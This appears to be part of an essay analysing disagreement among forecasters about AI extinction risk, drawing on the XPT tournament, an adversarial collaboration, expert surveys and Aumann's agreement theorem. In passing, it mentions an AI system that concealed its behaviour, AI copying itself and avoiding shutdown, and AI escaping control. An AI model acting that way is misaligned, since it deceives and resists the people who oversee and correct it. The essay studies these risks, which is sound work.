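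A model from accounting research shows why the spread alone says so little about how much the forecasters know. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, studied analysts who forecast a company's earnings. All the analysts share some public information with precision h, and each also has private information with precision s, where precision is the inverse of variance. Each analyst weights the two by their precision. In a large group, the expected results are:

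variance of the forecasts = s / (h + s)²

squared error of the group's mean = h / (h + s)²

The spread is greatest when private and public information are equally precise. It falls to zero when private information is worthless, because s is then zero, which is the common-prior result again. It is also small when private information is excellent, because everyone is then close to the truth.

Two groups can therefore have the same spread but very different accuracy. Let h be 1. If s is 0.25, the variance of the forecasts is 0.16 and the squared error of the mean is 0.64. If s is 4, the variance is still 0.16, but the squared error is only 0.04. Taking square roots gives errors of 0.8 and 0.2, so the second group's average is four times as accurate, though nobody could tell this from the forecasts.

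Anyone who also knows the error can calculate h and s. Barron and colleagues cite a study of analysts in which private information made up 20% of the total precision a year before the annual earnings announcement and 56% just before it. That calculation needs actual earnings, averaged over many forecasts. It also gives wrong results if analysts copy one another, because copying makes it harder to separate public from private information.

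### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could detect part of the noise without knowing the final outcome by asking people the same question again after they have forgotten their first answer. If someone says 1% in March and 6% in June without having learned anything new, much of the gap between that person and others is probably noise too.

Private evidence should stop causing disagreement once people share it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the classic theorem on this, which the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If people have the same prior and update correctly, and their current estimates are common knowledge, then those estimates must be identical. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the estimates, knows that the others know them, and so on. The paper also describes a more realistic version by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis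 Polemarchakis, in which two people take turns announcing their probabilities. Each announcement reveals something about the speaker's evidence, and the two reach agreement after a limited number of rounds.

XPT participants exchanged estimates and arguments for months, but few changed their minds. If most of the spread had come from evidence that only some participants had, these exchanges should have narrowed it considerably. This counts against private evidence as the main cause, though less strongly if participants hardly read what the others wrote.

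Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, looked for another sign of differing priors in economic forecasts. They used monthly predictions of American growth and inflation from about 26 professional forecasters between 1991 and 2008, made from one to 24 months ahead. News about the economy today does little to help predict its state two years from now, so forecasters who shared a model and differed only in the news they had seen should disagree least about the distant future.

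The economic forecasters studied by Patton and Timmermann disagreed more about inflation the further ahead they were forecasting. The standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.08 percentage points at one month, 0.32 at 12 months and 0.44 at 24 months. Forecasters also tended to remain optimists or pessimists. One in the most optimistic third on growth over the coming year had a 63% chance of being there again a year later, compared with 33% if positions were random. Patton and Timmermann fitted a model that allowed for differences in both information and beliefs about long-run growth and inflation, and only the differences in beliefs were statistically significant. They could not tell whether those beliefs came from different economic models or from different choices of historical data.

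AI forecasts show a somewhat similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute reported "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the XPT participants most and least concerned about AI. If the concerned participants had known important facts about AI that the others didn't, their forecasts for the next few years would probably have differed too. But this comparison is weaker than the economic one, because many facts that matter for extinction might not affect the shorter-run questions.

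### A general sense of danger

The Forecasting Research Institute describes XPT participants' estimates of AI, biological and nuclear risks as highly correlated. Private evidence about AI can't easily explain this, because knowing more about neural networks is no reason to expect a nuclear war. The risks overlap a little, since AI might help someone design a pathogen, but that does little to connect AI risk with nuclear risk.

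More plausibly, people apply a general view of how fragile civilisation is to every danger. A commenter on the institute's announcement called this a "strong global prior" that the world is or isn't dangerous, and suggested it may partly reflect personality. They proposed giving participants a personality test, expecting those who feared AI to score higher on neuroticism and on openness to unusual ideas. In a later project with sceptics and concerned participants, the institute also traced many disagreements to worldviews that go beyond AI.

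The correlation could also come from how people express small probabilities, because someone who writes "one in a million" for anything remote will do so for AI, pathogens and bombs. Satopää and colleagues list translating vague hunches into probabilities as a source of noise. This noise would be hard to detect by asking people again, because each person would probably translate their hunch the same way every time.

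A forecaster's general outlook can have a very large effect on an estimate made by multiplying probabilities, such as the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, the chance that it has dangerous goals, and the chance that it escapes control. titotal points out that multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to give results that differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose forecasters multiply six such probabilities and typically differ by a factor of two on each one. If their differences on the six steps are independent, the middle half of the final estimates will span about a factor of ten. If each forecaster is instead consistently optimistic or consistently pessimistic across all six steps, the middle half will span a factor of about 270. The AI experts' factor of 48 lies between the two.

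A single forecaster can also go wrong by overlooking correlations between steps. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming Trump would have to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. titotal thinks the likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was also likely to survive the later ones.

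Few of the tournament's forecasters may have reasoned this formally. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found no quantitative models, only the kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in. But even a forecaster who speculates informally has to take a position on several questions, and a pessimist can lean toward the more pessimistic answer on each.

### Tools and agents

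Field's 2025 survey measured AI experts' beliefs more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

The answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly. Others thought that advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

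These views affect how people interpret evidence as well as their starting estimates. In the earlier example of the AI system that concealed its behaviour, someone who regards AI as a tool may see an ordinary software fault, as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and give it a likelihood ratio of 1. If the sceptic at 0.1% takes this view while the colleague at 25% still uses a ratio of 3, this shared evidence widens the gap between their odds from a factor of 333 to a factor of 999. Patton and Timmermann cite a theoretical result by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that people who are unsure how to interpret signals may never agree, even after seeing the same signals forever.

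Field prefers another explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. The table gives the percentage of respondents who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
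| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

The first four concepts come from AI safety and the last two from ordinary machine learning. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it.

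Respondents who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was weak overall. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. There were only about ten of them, most from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more strongly than academics or industry staff did.

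The direction of causation is also unclear, as it is for the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about advanced AI. Field included a small experiment that bears on this. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were small enough to be due to chance. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one would expect the warnings to have had some effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

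### Who becomes an expert and who answers

Experts' priors may also differ from other people's because of how they became experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are inflated because AI research attracts people who believe in AI's power, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. They add that in the AI safety community, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside because they think advocates of restrictive policies must justify the high numbers. One reason the estimates might be too low is that people who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which would leave less worried people in the profession.

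Recruitment to the XPT gives the charge some support, since 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The commenter who proposed the personality test suggests that the experts who took part may also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because superforecasters enter tournaments regularly, while spending several months on one is odd for an expert. At least one participant described more mundane reasons for staying, including a sense of obligation and the prize money.

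This kind of selection explains the gap between the two groups better than it explains the disagreement among the AI experts, unless the tournament attracted people from both extremes. Recruiting mostly worried people would tend to narrow the spread in orders of magnitude, as it seems to have done among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security.

Critics of ESPAI have focused on its 15% response rate among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023. A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't show that there is any. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others. They made up about half of the respondents, so they would be only about a third of all researchers. The true median would then be at about the 37th percentile of the recorded answers, which is probably not close to zero. The spread would remain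 wide, because correcting for the bias would change the proportions of people who answered 0% and 50% but wouldn't remove either group.

Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic effect on who replied. Some groups responded less often, but their absence doesn't bias the results in a single direction. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate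 and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed activists can't explain the median.

That is a good answer to the worry about who responds, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who enters the field. Everyone whom AI Impacts invited had published at a leading AI venue, including the people who had hardly thought about extinction. Those people could have absorbed a belief in AI's power from their colleagues without considering where it might lead. Testing this would mean asking students for their estimates before they chose a specialism, and checking years later whether the ones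 who became AI researchers had been more worried from the start.

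## Why discussion did not bring the forecasters together

The XPT's participants argued for four months, with money at stake, and their estimates ended almost as far apart as they began. How much this counts against the estimates depends on why the participants still disagreed.

### The tournament's four stages

In the first stage, each forecaster entered probabilities and written reasons without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then formed separate teams of experts and superforecasters to compare and improve their forecasts. In the third stage they mixed the two groups, so an AI safety researcher who had estimated 20% might have to answer a superforecaster who had estimated 0.1%. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them.

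The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 paper by the tournament's designers, argues that if the other forecasters are skilled and trying to be right, a good guess at their answer should also be a good guess at the truth. In an earlier randomized experiment, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under the Brier score.

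Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to find out what others think, but no reason to agree with them. Someone who put the risk at 10% and expected the superforecasters' median to be 0.5% could report both numbers, and her reward would depend on the second. The incentive to change minds came from bonuses that the Forecasting Research Institute offered to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other people's forecasts well.

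These incentives had little effect. The institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The spread within teams can't have narrowed much either, because members would have had to revise their estimates.

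### Dropout and thin discussion

The most mundane explanation is that much of the discussion never took place, because about 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Those rates fit a starting group of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, rather than the reverse, and a final group of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed all four stages. Superforecasters therefore rose from 53% of the participants to 65% of those who finished, and had fewer and fewer experts to argue with. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the final count from the 2025 article.

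In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants described the process as slow and tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question, then waited what felt like more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the reasoning by the time it came. This participant found most other people's notes hasty, and knew the rest of the team as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another could not remember ever having a comment-thread conversation that changed anyone's beliefs, and had wanted to set up calls. A third blamed strong team identities, which may have made people stubborn.

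Other participants gave similar accounts elsewhere. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey thought the discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it over too many questions. One of the biology experts admitted going along with everyone else's predictions on AI for lack of anything to add.

If thin discussion were the main reason the forecasters did not converge, the spread would be a fairly hopeful sign. Participants would still have evidence they had not shared, so their combined estimates would contain more information than any of them had used. The biology expert's admission is less encouraging, because a copied forecast adds no information. But the explanation can be tested, because if it is right, better discussion should produce more agreement.

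### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to improve discussion through an adversarial collaboration, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. An adversarial collaboration is a joint project between people who disagree, in which each side has to describe the other's view fairly and both try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

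The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers expected each concerned participant to put the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 above 10%. Besides extinction, this covered only a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

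The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading a set of essays on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside specialists. The table gives both groups' estimates before and after the project.

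| Group | Median | Mean | Range at the start | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10%, then 0.12% | 0.54%, then 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25%, then 20% | 28.4%, then 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% on the log-odds scale. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end. The groups' final estimates did not overlap, since the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

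Not all of this small movement came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which may have come from the discussion. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

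Rosenberg and colleagues see this as moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. Ezra Karger rejects the idea more firmly in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours did not.

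Nobody has tried 1,000 hours of discussion, though, and the organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly. People with views nearer the middle might have changed their minds more easily. But if poor discussion had been the main obstacle to agreement in the XPT, eight weeks of much better discussion should have narrowed the gap between them by more than 8%.

### Where the two groups agreed

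Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

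The same difference in timing helps explain why the groups gave similar answers to the broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics put that risk at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. If the chance is the same each year, a 30% risk over a thousand years comes to only about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics could therefore take the danger from AI seriously and still think severe harm very unlikely this century. One of them told the organisers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

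Changing the definition of disaster without extending the deadline narrowed the gap much less. The groups' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%. So the groups weren't just disagreeing about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four questions: how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A sceptic could accept the concerned group's view on one of these and still give a low estimate because of the other three.

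### The search for cruxes

Participants spent much of the project looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers proposed about 250, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that, for a typical pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

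The sceptics' forecasts show why the effect was so small. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they gave such a finding a probability of around 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

This gives x ≈ 0.09%. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but they were almost sure there would be no such finding, and without one their estimate would barely fall.

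The same arithmetic limits every crux. If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, they should expect the gap between their forecasts, in percentage points, to be on average at least as wide after they learn the answer as before. They can expect the question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if a question existed that would greatly reduce the disagreement, people would already disagree less. The XPT's most and least concerned participants had given similar forecasts for the next few years, so it isn't surprising that a search limited to events before 2030 found so little.

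The two sides' forecasts also depended on different questions, so settling one side's questions would often not change the other side's forecasts. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about whether research on controlling AI would succeed, and a war between major powers would also have changed their forecasts. The sceptics' strongest cruxes were about new lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

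### Aumann's theorem

By Aumann's theorem, people who share a prior and update correctly must agree once their estimates are common knowledge. In the two-person case, both start with the same prior P over all the ways the world might be. Each person's information divides these possibilities into cells, and each person knows only which of their own cells contains the real world. Each person's estimate of an event E is then P(E | cell).

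Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's estimate is a and the second person's is b. Let M be the smallest set of possibilities that is commonly known to contain the real world. M is made up of whole cells of the first person's, and the estimate in each is a, so P(E | M) = a. M is also made up of whole cells of the second person's, and the estimate in each is b, so P(E | M) = b. Since P(E | M) has only one value, a = b.

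People can come to agree by sharing only their probabilities, without telling each other what they know. For example, suppose there are four boxes, numbered 1 to 4, with a red ball in boxes 1 and 4 and a blue ball in the other two. Someone picks box 1 at random. Ann is told that the number is 1 or 2, and if it had been 3 or 4, she would have been told that instead. Ben is told only that it isn't 4. Ann gives red a probability of 1/2, and Ben says 1/3. Ann then repeats 1/2. If the box had been number 3, she would have learned from Ben's answer that it wasn't 4, and she would now say 0. Ben can therefore rule out box 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

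Common knowledge of opinions was the assumption of the theorem that the forecasters came closest to meeting. XPT teams could see each other's forecasts, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration spent two months discussing theirs. This was close enough to strict common knowledge that the forecasts should have converged somewhat.

In 2002, the economist Robin Hanson showed from the same assumptions that if two people share a prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. Ben can't announce that Ann's next estimate will be higher than his, because if he knew that, he should already have raised his own. In the adversarial collaboration, anyone could have correctly predicted in the first week that one group's estimates would still be higher than the other's in the eighth. The participants therefore either started from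 different priors or did not update as the theorem requires.

### Slow change and long arguments

There is good evidence that the two groups started from different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades very unlikely from the outset. The concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, many large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread across them.

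The forecasters also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, and each seems 80% likely given the ones before it. A forecaster who trusts this kind of reasoning will multiply the probabilities and get about 33%. Another may find each step just as plausible but stay below 1%, believing that long arguments about unprecedented events nearly always go wrong somewhere, often at a point nobody thought to list. Discussing the individual steps for weeks won't bring these two together, because they already agree on them. Consistent with this, the sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would change their estimates.

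If priors are the main cause, each estimate reflects what a particular view of the world implies given the evidence, and gives an outsider little help in choosing between those views. Changes in the estimates can still be informative, because an outsider who interprets the evidence in the same way can multiply their own odds by the same factor. The three concerned participants who became more hopeful about regulation gave other people a reason to lower their estimates somewhat, even people who never accepted 25%.

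However, not every difference in priors is reasonable. In a later paper, Hanson argued that people who keep different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. If I learn that I would have had your prior if I had been born with your temperament, I need a reason to think my temperament is the better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and suggested that they may be more conscientious. Early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. If these traits explain why the two groups started so far apart, it's hard to see why either group should be confident in its starting point. Meeting deadlines, for example, has no obvious connection with knowing how fast the world will change.

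### Conciliatory and steadfast views

Philosophers have asked what a reasonable person should do when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, reaches a different conclusion. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen takes the conciliatory view that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other is wrong, because their own calculation is in doubt.

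Adam Elga defends a strict version, on which people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Under this principle, both sides of the adversarial collaboration should move to the midpoint between their final medians of 0.12% and 20%. That midpoint is about 10% if one averages the probabilities and 1.7% if one averages the log-odds, so the principle gives no definite answer until one chooses a scale.

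Elga also explains why his view requires less compromise in messy disputes than in the restaurant case. His example is two friends who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so each already thinks the other is usually wrong in this area, and neither regards the other as a peer on it. Sceptics and concerned forecasters are in much the same position. A safety researcher who thinks the sceptics are wrong about how fast AI will improve, what goals it will have and how governments will respond has no obvious reason to defer to them on the probability of extinction. Sceptics who think safety researchers are wrong about those questions have no obvious reason to defer either. Each group can also point to a credential that the other mostly lacks, either knowledge of AI or a record of accurate forecasts.

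Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view. Suppose the evidence really supports 20%, and one person says 20% while the other says 80%. If both move to 50% just because they disagree, the evidence no longer affects what they believe, and the person who judged it correctly has to move as far as the one who misjudged it. Kelly thinks the first person may be entitled to stay at or near 20%. In later work, he accepts that the opinions of peers are evidence too, but holds that the original evidence still counts alongside them.

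The usual reply is that being right feels much the same as being wrong. This is a serious problem for the forecasters and a worse one for an outsider. If Kelly is right, some XPT participants may have been fully justified in ignoring everyone else, but a minister reading the results can't tell which ones. The minister isn't defending a calculation of their own, so even a philosopher who holds the steadfast view should want the minister to treat both groups' opinions as evidence.

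Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take a harsher view in a 2004 paper that asks whether disagreements are honest. They call a disagreement honest if both people are trying to find the truth and hold themselves to the standards they apply to others. They use Aumann's theorem and later results to argue that two such people shouldn't knowingly keep disagreeing. Yet most people do so all the time, and most also rate their own judgment above average. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest in this sense, mainly because people deceive themselves about how reliable they are, not because they lie.

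Many of the 22 participants stressed how uncertain long-range forecasts are, and one sceptic described such forecasts as very unreliable. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of surprising new evidence. But in 2023 the participants had spent eight weeks with intelligent people who disagreed with them, and most had hardly moved. If they were only interested in evidence, it's not obvious why their peers' opinions should count for so much more than those of the people they had just debated.

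### Arguing without feedback

Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation close to Cowen and Hanson's. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently sifting through clues about the distant future, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nothing is likely to prove them wrong. A forecaster who exaggerates or dismisses the risk by 2100 won't soon be embarrassed, as one who exaggerates next year's inflation would be.

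They offer two findings in support. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated other participants' long-run estimates of AI risk.

The first finding could reflect either confirmation-seeking or honest differences in priors. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is better evidence of a mistake, because participants were answering a factual question about their colleagues and had a financial reason to get it right. But they may just have spent too much time with people who agreed with them. McCluskey, who thought others were underrating AI, wrote after the tournament that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who regarded its recent progress as hype.

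The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This pattern could appear whatever the true risk is, so it doesn't show that the low estimates are more accurate. If people assume that others think much as they do, those closest to the typical answer will predict it best. In this tournament, where more than half the participants were superforecasters, the typical answer was low.

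Both of Karger and colleagues' findings concern people who believe strongly in AI risk. Sceptics have the same opportunity to protect their opinions, since a forecaster who says that nothing terrible will happen can keep saying so every year without being contradicted. The tournament's checkable questions don't show which side is more prone to this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

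The tournament's design may have made it harder for people to change their minds. Delphi, an older method for collecting expert opinion, keeps participants anonymous throughout so that nobody has to back down in public. The XPT guaranteed anonymity only in the first stage. *Deep Analysis* quotes the 2025 article as saying that this "may have been a mistake", because people give up a position more easily if they have not publicly committed to it. A second tournament with half the teams anonymous could test this. If the anonymous teams came much closer to agreement than the others, some of the present spread would be due to reluctance to give up a position publicly.

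If confirmation-seeking is the main cause, the estimates for 2100 are less informative than they would be under either of the other explanations. They would mostly show which side a person had joined, and the written reasons would be justifications added afterwards. An outsider would do better to look at forecasts that people expect to see tested. Someone who moved against their own side would also deserve unusual attention, since a person defending a position would not do that.

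### Newcomers and experts at a public debate

A small study from 2026 suggests that discussion can change the estimates of people who haven't made up their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after an event at Harvard in March. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

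The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Prior knowledge made a large difference. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

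This is weak evidence about experts because there were only ten of them, and they had judged their own expertise. The event was also built around one speaker's case, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. Respondents chose from seven broad ranges, so small changes would not have shown up. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates from 0.0001% to 2%, all of which would have fallen into the lowest range, "under 5%".

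Still, the pattern fits the earlier results. The arguments were new evidence for people who hadn't heard them, and may also have put social pressure on them, since the survey repeated its questions right after a talk about extinction. People who had spent years on the subject had already taken most of those arguments into account, so they had little reason to change their estimates on hearing them again. The experts in the XPT and the concerned half of the adversarial collaboration were mostly in that position, but the superforecasters were not, at least at the beginning. The nine superforecasters in the follow-up belonged to a group that typically spent 80 hours on the case for AI risk, and the group's median rose by 0.02 percentage points. This is evidence against the suspicion, held by some readers of the XPT results, that the superforecasters were sceptical only because they had never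 properly encountered that case.

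## Whether the numbers track anything that can be checked

Nobody can score an estimate of extinction by 2100, but the people who gave one in the XPT also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. If the forecasters who were most accurate about those events had clustered around one figure for extinction, an outsider would have some reason to prefer that figure. The third premise of the argument from spread, that no available test shows whose estimates are near the truth, would then be too strong.

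### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The 172 seems to count each date and part of the tournament's 59 questions separately.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the scores do reflect large differences in skill.

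Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

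Each of these four results favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. Together they count for little more than one result, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios.

The experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than the superforecasters', but this may reflect a general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32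 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts' better record on AI progress may therefore be a weak reason to trust their 3% estimate of extinction risk over the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress can explain only part of their disagreement with the AI experts. Rose Hadshar's overview of the tournament's AI forecasts, written with the institute, reports a survey in which participants reconsidered extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the question that assumed AGI covered extinction from any cause and did not define extinction. Assuming AGI, the experts' median was still six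 times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner has a reason to raise their estimate, but their group's figures suggest it would still be nearer 1% than 6%.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast did better by about one standard deviation, as one would expect from averaging out noise. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

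This is a poor result for the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about their extinction estimates than it seems. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Applied to extinction, the no-change rule gives a probability of zero every year and would be right until extinction happened, so failing to beat it would not show that a forecaster is bad at estimating the risk.

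### What a missing correlation can show

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This supports the third premise. A minister who consulted only the best short-range forecasters would still find much the same disagreement about extinction.

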